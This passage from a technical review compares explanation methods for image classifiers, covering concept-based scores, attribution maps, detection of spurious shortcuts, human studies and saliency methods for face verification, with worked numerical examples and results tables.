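The values are probability errors for a ResNet-50 that classifies objects into 101 categories, averaged over ten runs. SURF's zero for the perfect explanation was guaranteed, because its formula has the same form as the final layer. ICE's measure still gave a perfect faithfulness score when the importances were random. ConceptSHAP's measure, at least in its original version, scored completely random explanations better than perfect ones. One reason may be that a trained network can recover the classes from random directions, as in concept bottleneck models. With random importances, the class given by SURF's calculation still matched the network's prediction for 97.5% of the images, so checking only that class would be misleading.

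Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods of discovering concepts, with five concepts per output. ACE, FACE and ConEx were not among them. CDISCO finds directions with singular value decomposition, another kind of factorization, and MCD lets a concept cover several directions. HU-MCD is a variant of MCD that uses a segmentation model to find concepts.

| Method | Probability error, objects | Same top class as the network, objects | Accuracy for CelebA attributes |
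|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 50.7% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 51.0% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 19.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 76.1% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 81.9% |

CDISCO, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT did badly on both tasks. ICE usually led to the right class but gave poor probabilities. The sparse autoencoder was the most faithful for objects, while MCD was better for the CelebA attributes. A third test used a vision transformer that estimates age. Explanations from the sparse autoencoder differed from the network's estimate by 3.7 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO. The non-negative factorizations could not be used in this test because the transformer has negative activations.

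Kumar and Ahuja offer two reasons for the errors. Most of the methods find concepts from the images of one class, so these concepts describe images of other classes poorly. The methods also rarely require the concepts to reproduce the logits. MCD does account for the logits, but only with a remainder that has no interpretation and cannot appear in the explanation. When the methods found more concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, while CDISCO, ConceptSHAP, CRAFT and ICE barely improved or got worse.

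CRAFT's result needs some caution because its importances are shares of variance, which have no sign and were not designed as weights for calculating a logit. In the zebra example, shares of 0.8 and 0.2 would give 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 instead of 3. The error therefore comes partly from using the shares as weights, but a user who reads them as contributions to the logit will be misled in the same way. SURF also tests only the final layer, where the network's calculation is linear, so it cannot judge explanations of earlier layers. It does not test whether the concepts' names or heatmaps are right.

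### Gains and inherited errors

If its concepts are correct, a combined explanation can show whether a bright patch stands for colour, texture or shape. The map can also help users check the CAV. For example, the CelebA vector for "necktie" is nearly the same as the one for "beard". If the "necktie" map lit up around the chin, the user would know that something was wrong, but a TCAV score would not reveal the problem.

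But the combination also has two sources of error. Schrouff and colleagues say that their method has the limitations of both methods it combines, since it needs a reliable CAV and its scores depend on the baseline. Visual-TCAV is also limited by the coarse grid of Grad-CAM. ConEx multiplies two maps, so a region that the concept map misses stays dark, however much it contributed to the logit.

The map also cannot reveal a faulty CAV if the confused properties occupy the same place. A vector labelled "stripes" may really respond to black-and-white colouring, but its map would still be bright on the zebra's flank, where the user expects it, which would make the wrong label more convincing. To separate the two properties, the user would have to edit the photograph, for instance by making the stripes brown and cream, and see how the logit changes.

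## Which approach does better when both are tested on the same question?

Comparing an attribution map with a concept score requires a question that either can be used to answer, and a network whose behaviour is known from some other test. Kim and colleagues made such a comparison in their TCAV paper, and TCAV did clearly better. Later comparisons gave more mixed results, partly because experimenters differed in what they supplied to each method.

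### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues added written captions to pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the object, so a network could classify the pictures from the caption alone. In other versions, they replaced the correct caption with a random word, such as "rabbit", in a fixed share of the pictures. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. When that share was 100%, the caption was practically useless for predicting the class.

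Each network was tested on pictures without captions to find out what it had learned. A network that relied on the object should still do well, and one that relied on the caption should do badly. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks. For cucumbers, it was higher in networks trained with less reliable captions.

They then computed two CAVs per class, one from ordinary pictures of the object and one from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. The TCAV scores closely followed the accuracy results. The object's score was high in every network for cabs, and for cucumbers it rose as the captions became less reliable.

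Kim and colleagues tested attribution maps with 50 online workers, using only the networks trained with 0% and 100% wrong captions. Each worker saw maps from one network, made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each of six tasks, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, rated from 1 to 10 how important the object and the caption were to the network, and rated how confident they were in these answers.

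With the maps, workers identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, their ratings either showed no significant difference between the concepts or were higher for the wrong one. Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led workers to the right answer, the other did not.

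### How fair was the comparison?

This is good evidence that people can misread attribution maps, but weaker evidence that the maps contain less information than TCAV scores. Kim and colleagues judged the maps by what people concluded from them, but judged TCAV directly by its scores. To compare the two on the same basis, they could have shown the workers a chart of TCAV scores, or calculated how much of each map's attribution fell on the caption.

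These two ways of judging a map can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a caption covers 5% of a picture, and each of its pixels scores 4 while every other pixel scores 1. The caption is four times as bright as its surroundings but receives only about 17% of the total attribution (20 of every 115 units). A reader judging the caption's importance would have to choose between brightness and total, and the map doesn't show which to use.

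The experimenters also gave TCAV the right two concepts, so it only had to compare them. ICON had the same advantage in its skin-cancer test, where the list of concepts included the artifact. The maps needed no such list, but this didn't help them because the workers already knew which two things to compare.

The choice of maps may also have affected the results of the human study. Integrated Gradients can make the edges of letters visible whether or not the network uses them, and the study did not include Grad-CAM, which separates classes better.

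The accuracy test is only an approximate guide to what the network used. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can recognise the class from the object alone. It doesn't show that the caption matters less when both are present, because the network might then use either one. Putting wrong captions on the pictures, as De Santis and colleagues later did with letter tags, would have tested which one the network follows when they conflict. So the workers who rated the caption as more important than the cab for the network trained on perfect captions were not necessarily wrong. The network trained on random captions is a clearer case, because those captions didn't help it predict the class. For its cab pictures, the workers still saw no significant difference in importance between the cab and the caption.

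### The BAM benchmark

Yang and Kim (2019) note in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that the caption experiment had no numerical measure for the maps. Their benchmark, BAM, provides one. Kim is also the first author of the TCAV paper.

"Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance" pasted cut-out photographs of objects, such as dogs and backpacks, at random positions into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Combining each of ten kinds of object with each of ten kinds of scene gave 100,000 pictures. One network was trained to identify the object and another to identify the scene. When the objects were removed, the object network's accuracy was 9.7%, no better than guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The objects must therefore matter more to the object network than to the scene network.

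For each attribution method, Yang and Kim scaled the maps to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the values inside the pasted object. For TCAV, they used the TCAV score of the object. The benchmark's main measure is the difference between the two networks:

model contrast score = value in the object network − value in the scene network

A method that gave dogs 0.6 in the object network and 0.2 in the scene network would have a contrast of 0.4. TCAV had the highest contrast, followed by Grad-CAM and then SmoothGrad. The plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation had lower contrast than these three.

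This test puts the two approaches on more equal terms than the caption experiment did. Both produce a number, and in both cases the experimenters specify the object, with an outline for the maps and example pictures for TCAV. For the dog vector, the experimenters took 100 pictures with dogs and 100 without from the benchmark, which avoided the problem of mismatched example pictures. But the contrast depends on each method's scale. A TCAV score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a small change in sensitivity can move it from 0 to 1. The average over a region of a map is usually well below 1, because the brightest pixel sets the top of the scale. TCAV's small lead over Grad-CAM is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method.

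A second test avoids the scale problem by using correlation. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks on pictures in which every bamboo forest contained a dog, and varied how many of the other nine scene types also had dogs, from none to all. Removing the dogs lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only bamboo forests had them, but only from 95% to 93% when every scene type did. TCAV's scores for the dog had the highest correlation with this drop, again closely followed by Grad-CAM. The other methods' values changed far less, and guided backpropagation outlined the dog every time.

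The drops are less gradual than the design suggests, at 14 to 21 percentage points for dogs in up to six kinds of scene and no more than 2 points for dogs in seven or more. The correlation therefore mostly measures whether a method can distinguish a network that uses the dog from one that doesn't. TCAV and Grad-CAM could make this distinction. On this benchmark, the choice of attribution method mattered more than the choice between attribution maps and concept scores.

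BAM's other two tests cannot be applied to TCAV, because they compare individual pictures and a TCAV score describes a whole class. One checks whether the scene network's map gives a pasted object less attribution than the patch of scene it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on this test. In the other, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the network's output. Most of the other attribution methods still gave the dog's region much more attribution than before, in over 80% of the pictures. BAM does not show that TCAV would avoid such false positives on single images.

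### Shortcuts that nobody has named

In both experiments, the testers knew which features to compare, unlike an auditor looking for an unexpected shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

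They trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a network relied on this signal, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They required more than 85% of predictions to switch for a network with the shortcut and less than 10% for a normal one. Because this test changes the feature itself, it gives stronger evidence that a network relies on the feature than accuracy on uncaptioned pictures does.

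Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the added signal, with 1 meaning identical. For tags on hand X-rays, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored between 0.65 and 0.67, and guided backpropagation scored 0.81. None of the four scored above 0.21 for a blurred background, so the maps could locate a tag but not blur.

They also marked the tag in networks that did not use it. For the dog pictures, the similarity to the ideal map was almost the same either way:

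| Attribution method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

In this dataset, a bright tag was almost no evidence that the network relied on it. The gap between the two networks was wider for hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the network with the shortcut and 0.46 for the normal one.

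TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms. It missed the blur even when they supplied blurred pictures as a concept. When they tested only the parts of the hand a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for the normal network and the one with the shortcut were statistically indistinguishable.

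TCAV can miss a shortcut because it scores each concept separately. Suppose a layer has one activation for the wrist and one for the tag. The gradient of the logit is (2, 0) in a normal network and (2, 3) in a network that uses the tag as a shortcut. The CAV for the wrist is (1, 0), so the sensitivity to the wrist is 2 in both networks. Only a CAV for the tag, (0, 1), would show the difference, because the sensitivity to the tag is 0 in the normal network and 3 in the network with the shortcut. An auditor who doesn't think to test the tag will get the same scores from both networks.

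Automatic concept discovery could help if it found the tag, but ACE has to isolate the tag as a segment before it can group such segments into a concept. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Attribution maps can be made without a list of concepts, but the auditor has to choose a suitable image. A map can't highlight a tag in an X-ray that has none, even if the network would react strongly to one. The auditor also has to request the map for the class that the tag predicts. Blur is even harder to detect because it extends over the whole background, where neighbouring pixels differ less than they would in a sharp photograph. Even a map that correctly highlighted the background would not show whether the network used the blur, the colours or the objects there.

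Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) searches for unknown shortcuts by grouping many attribution maps into clusters, each of which may correspond to a different way of reaching a decision. For example, a cluster of horse pictures whose maps are bright in the corners would lead an auditor to the copyright tag. But Delzer and Bender found in 2026 that SpRAy works poorly with complex features and with datasets where the shortcut almost always accompanies the class. This limitation is serious because most of the methods they tested for repairing a network require labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut, and labelling them by hand is often impractical.

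### Would a user reject the defective network?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. A useful explanation should lower the rating of the classifier with the shortcut.

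| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The table gives median ratings. Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the defective network, though users of SmoothGrad and TCAV rated it a point lower than the normal one. With a warning, only the TCAV users rejected it, giving it a median of 2, but they weren't enthusiastic about the normal network either, which got a 3. This result supports using TCAV to confirm a suspected problem, but gives little support for using it to find a problem nobody suspects.

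### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity measures used in this work are hard to interpret and can't be compared across types of explanation. In their simplified setup, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test with a known signal, where a perfect map scored 1. That high score may depend on how they set up the similarity measure, since Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues report a similarity below 0.0003 for two random images. Still, it is a good reason to want a measure with an obvious baseline.

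Cardozo and colleagues therefore train a separate classifier, the detector, which takes one explanation and predicts whether it came from a network that relies on a shortcut. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The score is the detector's accuracy, and 50% means that the explanations gave it no usable information.

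The pictures showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the shortcut was a small square, a stripe or random noise. The researchers compared Integrated Gradients with Concept Model Extraction, a concept method that predicts the values of labelled concepts from a network's activations. They did not test TCAV.

| Dataset and shortcut | Detector accuracy with maps | Detector accuracy with concepts |
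|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 56.9% |

The maps did better in five of the six comparisons. One likely reason is that a map contains many more numbers than a set of concept predictions. More surprisingly, the detector could almost always recognise a defective 3dshapes network from maps of pictures that lacked the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used.

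The 52% from the caption experiment may therefore reflect people's difficulty in reading attribution maps rather than a lack of information in the maps. But the detector had an advantage no auditor has, because it trained on maps from 140 networks with known answers, and half of those networks had the exact shortcut it was looking for. Human viewers did not know the shortcut. A separate and more practical question is whether a detector trained on squares would recognise a network that relies on a hospital tag.

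### Judging and correcting predictions

An explanation might also help people notice when a classifier is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of this, each with 50 online participants. (The first author, Sunnie Kim, is not the Kim who developed TCAV.) The studies tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be easier to explain. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of a picture and can display that evidence as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of a picture with patches from training pictures, called prototypes. A prototype resembles a concept shown by example, but none of the four methods tests a concept the user names.

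In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on photographs of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. With the other three methods, they also accepted more than half of the wrong predictions (53.6% to 62.8%).

In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes, without the class names, and picked the class they thought was correct. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

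| Method, bird photographs | Correct choices when the network was right | Correct choices when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested |

Grad-CAM maps were quite helpful to participants when the network was right. When it was wrong, participants did hardly better than guessing, so the maps were of little use for correcting it. On ImageNet pictures, participants' accuracy with Grad-CAM was 51.2% when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Participants' confidence in the prediction barely correlated with how well the maps overlapped with the object.

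Participants nevertheless said they wanted explanations. They would give them up only for a network that was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. They rated their understanding of the methods at 3.7 out of 5 before the task, 3.8 after it, and 3.5 once they had seen their results. In this study, both their preferences and their self-rated understanding were poor guides to how well they did.

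*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking participants to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for presenting prototypes differently from how the networks use them, for example by not showing the activation values that feed into the decision. This criticism is a reason not to rank ProtoPNet and ProtoTree by these results. It applies less to the four-way choices with Grad-CAM, where answers are right or wrong rather than ratings on a scale.

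### Predicting what a network will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn something from attribution maps that they can apply to new pictures. Each of the 1,150 participants first studied pictures together with the network's predictions and maps, then predicted the network's output for new pictures without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage kept participants from reading the answer off the explanation, which may have happened in the zebra study by Schrouff and colleagues.

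In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it classified leaves that non-experts struggle to tell apart. The third used ImageNet pictures, half of which the network had misclassified. The score is the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who studied the same pictures without maps. A control group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas and were unrelated to the network.

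| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. Knowing the location of the evidence was nearly enough here, because anyone who noticed that the maps highlighted areas outside the animal could work out the rule. The maps helped less for leaves and not at all for ImageNet. Colin and colleagues found that measures of faithfulness did not predict which maps would be useful. The difficulty of telling from a map what feature the network had used, as opposed to where it was, better predicted failure.

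Concepts are supposed to supply that missing information. In the CRAFT study, which used the same kind of score, concepts combined with maps clearly beat the best attribution method only for huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants had to identify the features that biased a network, using artificial pictures where the right answer was known. Participants given concept-based explanations did no better than those given no explanation.

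## How do attribution maps explain a face match?

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a face verification system has to compare people who were mostly absent from its training data. The network therefore turns each photograph into an embedding, often a list of 512 numbers, and the system measures how similar two embeddings are. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

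where a and b are the embeddings and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. The system reports a match if s exceeds a threshold, which its operators can set so that, for example, only one in 10,000 pairs of different people passes.

Suppose an embedding has only three numbers.

| Dimension | First face | Second face | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | −2/9 |

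Both embeddings have a length of 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products, 4/9 or about 0.44. The pair matches if the threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. At either threshold, the first two dimensions are evidence for a match and the third is evidence against it. The dimensions have no names and no positions on the face, so an explanation has to trace this evidence back to the photographs.

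If we hold the second embedding fixed, the similarity is a weighted sum of the first embedding's entries, and the second embedding supplies the weights. A class logit has the same form. We can therefore apply attribution methods for classifiers to the similarity, treating it almost like the logit of a class called "looks like the second photograph". The resulting map is specific to that pair, so the same photograph may get a different map when the system compares it with a photograph of someone else.

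### Grad-CAM on a similarity score

Applying Grad-CAM to a match means replacing the gradient of the logit with the gradient of the similarity. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) explains why this works badly. Grad-CAM's averaging does no harm in classifiers that pool each feature map to a single number, but face recognition networks usually flatten the feature maps into one long list and give each position its own weights.

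Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 at the eyes and 4 at the mouth, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying the activation by the gradient at each position gives 1 at the eyes and −2 at the mouth, so the channel is evidence for the match at the eyes and against it at the mouth. Grad-CAM instead weights the whole channel by its average gradient, which is zero here, so the channel adds nothing to the map. A variant called Grad-CAM-Elementwise avoids this by multiplying at each position.

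### Covering parts of one face

Masking methods are easy to apply to face matches because they need only the similarity score. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (Lu and Ebrahimi, 2023) adapts RISE into a method called S-RISE. S-RISE covers random parts of one face, compares the result with the other face, and adds up the masks, each weighted by the similarity it produced. Since these similarities are mostly positive, the sum can rank pixels by how much they support a match, but it doesn't naturally show which pixels count against one.

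*Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) describes CorrRISE, which uses a correlation instead. It makes 1,000 masks, each with ten randomly placed black squares of 30×30 pixels on a 112×112 image. For each pixel, it calculates the correlation across the masks between whether the pixel was visible and how similar the faces were. Suppose a pixel on the nose is visible under two masks, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.6, and hidden under two others, with similarities of 0.4 and 0.3. The correlation is 0.95, so CorrRISE would mark the nose as a similar region. A negative correlation means that hiding the pixel tends to raise the similarity, and CorrRISE marks such pixels as dissimilar.

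Lu and colleagues place square masks on only one face at a time, since a network may match two unrelated faces merely because both are masked. Masking one face reduces this off-distribution problem, but ten squares can still hide up to 72% of the picture.

### Tracing the embedding back to pixels

Feature-guided gradient backpropagation (FGGB) starts from the products of the embedding entries. As Zhang and Günther describe it, FGGB traces each product back to the pixels separately, which gives one map per dimension, and puts these maps on a common scale. It then combines them:

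map = Σ (vᵢ − θ) × eᵢ

Here vᵢ is the product for dimension i, eᵢ is its map, and θ is a threshold. Positive values in the result mark similar regions and negative values mark dissimilar ones.

Raising the threshold θ from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the weights in the three-number example from 0.34, 0.12 and −0.32 to 0.14, −0.08 and −0.52. The second dimension now opposes the match instead of supporting it, although neither face has changed. Zhang and Günther say that the FGGB paper doesn't explain how to choose θ. They assumed that it comes from the equal error rate, the point at which a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs.

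Xu, Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Discriminative Deep Feature Visualization for Explainable Face Recognition*, also subtract a threshold from the products, but to find the pixels they train a second network to rebuild the face from the recognition network's feature maps. They set a channel's strongest activation to zero, rebuild the face, and see which part changes. The map depends on both networks. Because the two train together, the method cannot explain a match by a system that is already in use.

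Lu and colleagues compared several of these methods on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of photographs. Their version of the deletion and insertion tests measures the percentage accuracy of verification as pixels are removed or restored. They tested the maps of similar regions on pairs of photographs of the same person, and the maps of dissimilar regions on pairs of different people. A third masking method, xFace, covers the face systematically instead of at random.

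| Method | Similar regions, deletion | Similar regions, insertion | Dissimilar regions, deletion | Dissimilar regions, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.00 | 68.90 | not tested | not tested |
| xFace | 25.54 | 87.13 | 75.59 | 92.70 |
| FGGB | 25.67 | 84.43 | 44.99 | 93.06 |
| CorrRISE | 23.37 | 87.15 | 79.64 | 90.23 |

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. CorrRISE did best on similar regions, though its lead over xFace on insertion is negligible, and it did worst on dissimilar ones. Lu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because two different people's faces already have a low similarity score. Covering part of one face can hardly change that score, which leaves little variation for computing a correlation.

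Their remedy adds a composite picture for each mask, with the first face where the black squares would be and the second face everywhere else. If the squares contain a part that differs strongly between the two people, the composite looks much less like the second person. Including this drop in similarity in the calculation lowers the deletion score for dissimilar regions from 79.64 to 63.65 and raises the insertion score to 93.60, but FGGB still performs much better on deletion.

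The deletion scores for pairs of different people may be misleading. The test removes pixels from every image in the dataset, so a network may match two faces only because both have holes in them.

### Where on the face?

Software usually crops and centres a face before the network receives it. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, found that most attribution methods then highlight a large area in the middle of the picture, so the user learns almost nothing. They argue that a useful map would show where the evidence lies on the face rather than in the picture, because a nose can be in different places in two photographs.

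Their method fits a three-dimensional model of a face to the photograph. It covers a small patch around one point of the model and records the drop in the network's confidence at the matching point of a standard frontal face. It repeats this for points all over the face and corrects for places where the points are crowded together. For verification, confidence is how far the similarity lies on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a true match with a similarity of 0.44 has a confidence of 0.14. If covering the nose lowers the similarity to 0.24, the confidence falls to −0.06, so the nose scores 0.20.

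Maps from different photographs now line up, so John and colleagues can average them into one map for the whole network. Trends were visible after about 100 images, and the map hardly changed after 1,000. For the recognition network VGG-Face, the triangle formed by the eyes and nose mattered most, and the mouth and chin less. The verification map looked similar, but John and colleagues made it by covering the same region of both faces, which CorrRISE avoids. Averaging also hides anything peculiar to one person, such as a scar that decides a match.

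John and colleagues also applied the method to a gender classifier, and the map was brightest at the corners of the eyes. They suspected that the classifier was responding to eye make-up, because the training photographs showed celebrities. They tested it on a few pictures from the internet of people with and without eye make-up. The classifier was less confident that men wearing make-up were male, and sometimes it changed its answer. The map showed only the location, and a few pictures can support the guess about make-up but can't measure the size of the effect.

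### FAME

Zhang and Günther's method, Feature Activation Map Explanation (FAME), changes the photograph gradually to weaken the match, rather than covering parts of the image, and then checks which pixels changed. The procedure comes from earlier work by Günther and others on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network give a wrong answer.

FAME holds the other face's embedding fixed and repeats the step

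x ← x − η × g / max|g|

where x is the current picture, g is the gradient of the similarity with respect to its pixels, and max|g| is the largest absolute value in g. The step size η is 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. If three pixels have gradients of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.002, one step darkens the first by a full level, brightens the second by half a level and darkens the third by a tenth. After 500 steps, FAME takes the absolute difference between the final picture and the original, blurs it, and uses it as the map. To map dissimilar regions, it changes the picture so that the similarity rises.

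Like Integrated Gradients, FAME collects gradients from many pictures instead of one. But its values don't add up to the similarity, and the absolute difference discards whether a pixel became brighter or darker. A small change that confuses the network may differ from a change that removes a facial feature. FAME shows where small changes can confuse the network, which is related to but not the same as what the match depends on.

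Zhang and Günther also used this procedure to test an assumption behind Grad-CAM, that each cell of the last feature map describes the block of pixels underneath it. They changed pixels until a single cell had no activation left. In IResNet34, a fairly shallow face network, the changed pixels were mostly in a fixed area near the cell. In the deeper IResNet50 and IResNet101, cells in the top row depended on pixels in the centre of the face. Enlarging a 7×7 heatmap to fit the photograph can therefore highlight the forehead when the evidence came from the nose.

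The conclusion that such heatmaps are unreliable is based on example pictures that FAME itself produced. The direction of the effect is believable, but these examples don't show how large the error usually is. FAME's maps for faces are not very precise either. Their blur has a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels, so a single changed pixel spreads into a spot about as wide as one of Grad-CAM's 16-pixel blocks.

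### How much better are FAME's maps?

Zhang and Günther tested FAME on three collections of faces. AR Face includes people wearing sunglasses or scarves, SCface has surveillance camera pictures taken at different distances, and CFP pairs frontal photographs with other frontal photographs or profiles. They removed or restored pixels in only one face of each pair and measured verification accuracy. The table gives deletion and insertion scores for IResNet101, in percent.

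| Method | AR Face, sunglasses | SCface, far away | CFP, frontal to profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.62 / 77.89 | 54.51 / 54.40 | 74.91 / 85.21 |
| Grad-CAM-Elementwise | 60.44 / 90.09 | 52.41 / 59.48 | 59.26 / 94.36 |
| FGGB | 58.09 / 83.71 | 52.17 / 57.91 | 58.66 / 90.85 |
| CorrRISE | 58.39 / 91.24 | 51.38 / 58.79 | 56.31 / 96.07 |
| FAME | 56.12 / 92.07 | 52.73 / 60.15 | 55.82 / 96.24 |

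Ordinary Grad-CAM clearly performs worst. On the profile pairs, Grad-CAM-Elementwise closes most of the gap to FAME by treating each position separately instead of averaging the gradients. It still enlarges a 7×7 grid, as Grad-CAM does, which suggests that averaging the gradients does more harm in these tests than slightly misplacing evidence.

The gap between FAME and CorrRISE on the profile pairs is too small to be a reason to prefer either method, at 0.49 percentage points for deletion and 0.17 for insertion. With 700 pairs in this test, 0.17 points is about one pair. CorrRISE also depends on random masks, and Zhang and Günther used 500 of them, half the 1,000 that Lu and colleagues recommend. When Lu and colleagues made the same reduction, the deletion score on LFW got worse by 0.21 points.

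FAME had the best score in most but not all conditions, despite the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms the other methods. On distant surveillance pictures, only Grad-CAM had a worse deletion score than FAME. On frontal pairs, CorrRISE had a slightly better insertion score than FAME (96.81 against 96.71) but a much worse deletion score. On AR Face pictures without sunglasses or scarves, every method scored between 50% and 54% on both tests, so these pictures barely distinguished the methods. FAME's speed is a more practical advantage over CorrRISE and FGGB. Processing the 700 pairs one after another took about 35 minutes with FAME, 124 with CorrRISE and 159 with FGGB, though Grad-CAM took only 6.

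Zhang and Günther also tested FAME as an explanation of ordinary classifiers, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. FullGrad-CAM, which combines gradients from the input and all intermediate layers, overlapped best with the object, at 33.1% against 29.1% for FAME at the middle of three brightness thresholds. FAME did best when they removed the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, with a drop in ROAD score of 0.43, compared with 0.27 for Grad-CAM, the next best. FAME was still ahead at 30%, but FullGrad-CAM beat it at 50%. FAME therefore seems good at finding the few most influential pixels, which need not cover the whole object. The researchers omitted the insertion test from this comparison because they expected it to need larger connected regions than a pixel-level method produces, and FAME might have done worse on it.

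### The inpainting game

All these scores come from changing pixels without knowing the correct map. *Explainable Face Recognition* (Williford, May and Byrne, 2020) introduces the inpainting game, a test in which the correct map is known.

Each question uses three pictures. The probe is the photograph to explain, and the mate is another photograph of the same person. The nonmate is a copy of the mate in which software has repainted one region, such as the nose, so that the network identifies it as a different person. Suppose the probe has a similarity of 0.6 to the mate and 0.3 to the nonmate. The mate and nonmate differ only in the nose, so the difference of 0.3 must come from the nose, and a good map of why the network scores the mate higher should highlight it.

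Repainting part of a face, such as the nose, often doesn't change which identity a network matches it to. Williford and colleagues started with 3,648 triplets from 95 people and eight facial regions. They kept a triplet only if the network matched the original probe to the mate and a repainted copy of the probe to the nonmate, with both matches above the network's threshold. For a ResNet-101 network, 543 triplets (15%) remained. Each network needs its own selection, because a change that affects one network's match may not affect another's.

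To score a map, the testers replace the pixels it marks in the probe with the corresponding pixels from the repainted probe, then check whether the network switches to the nonmate. Marking the whole face would make the switch easy, so they compare methods at a fixed rate of false alarms, meaning pixels marked outside the repainted region. Swapping in repainted pixels is a cleaner intervention than painting grey holes, because the new pixels still form a face.

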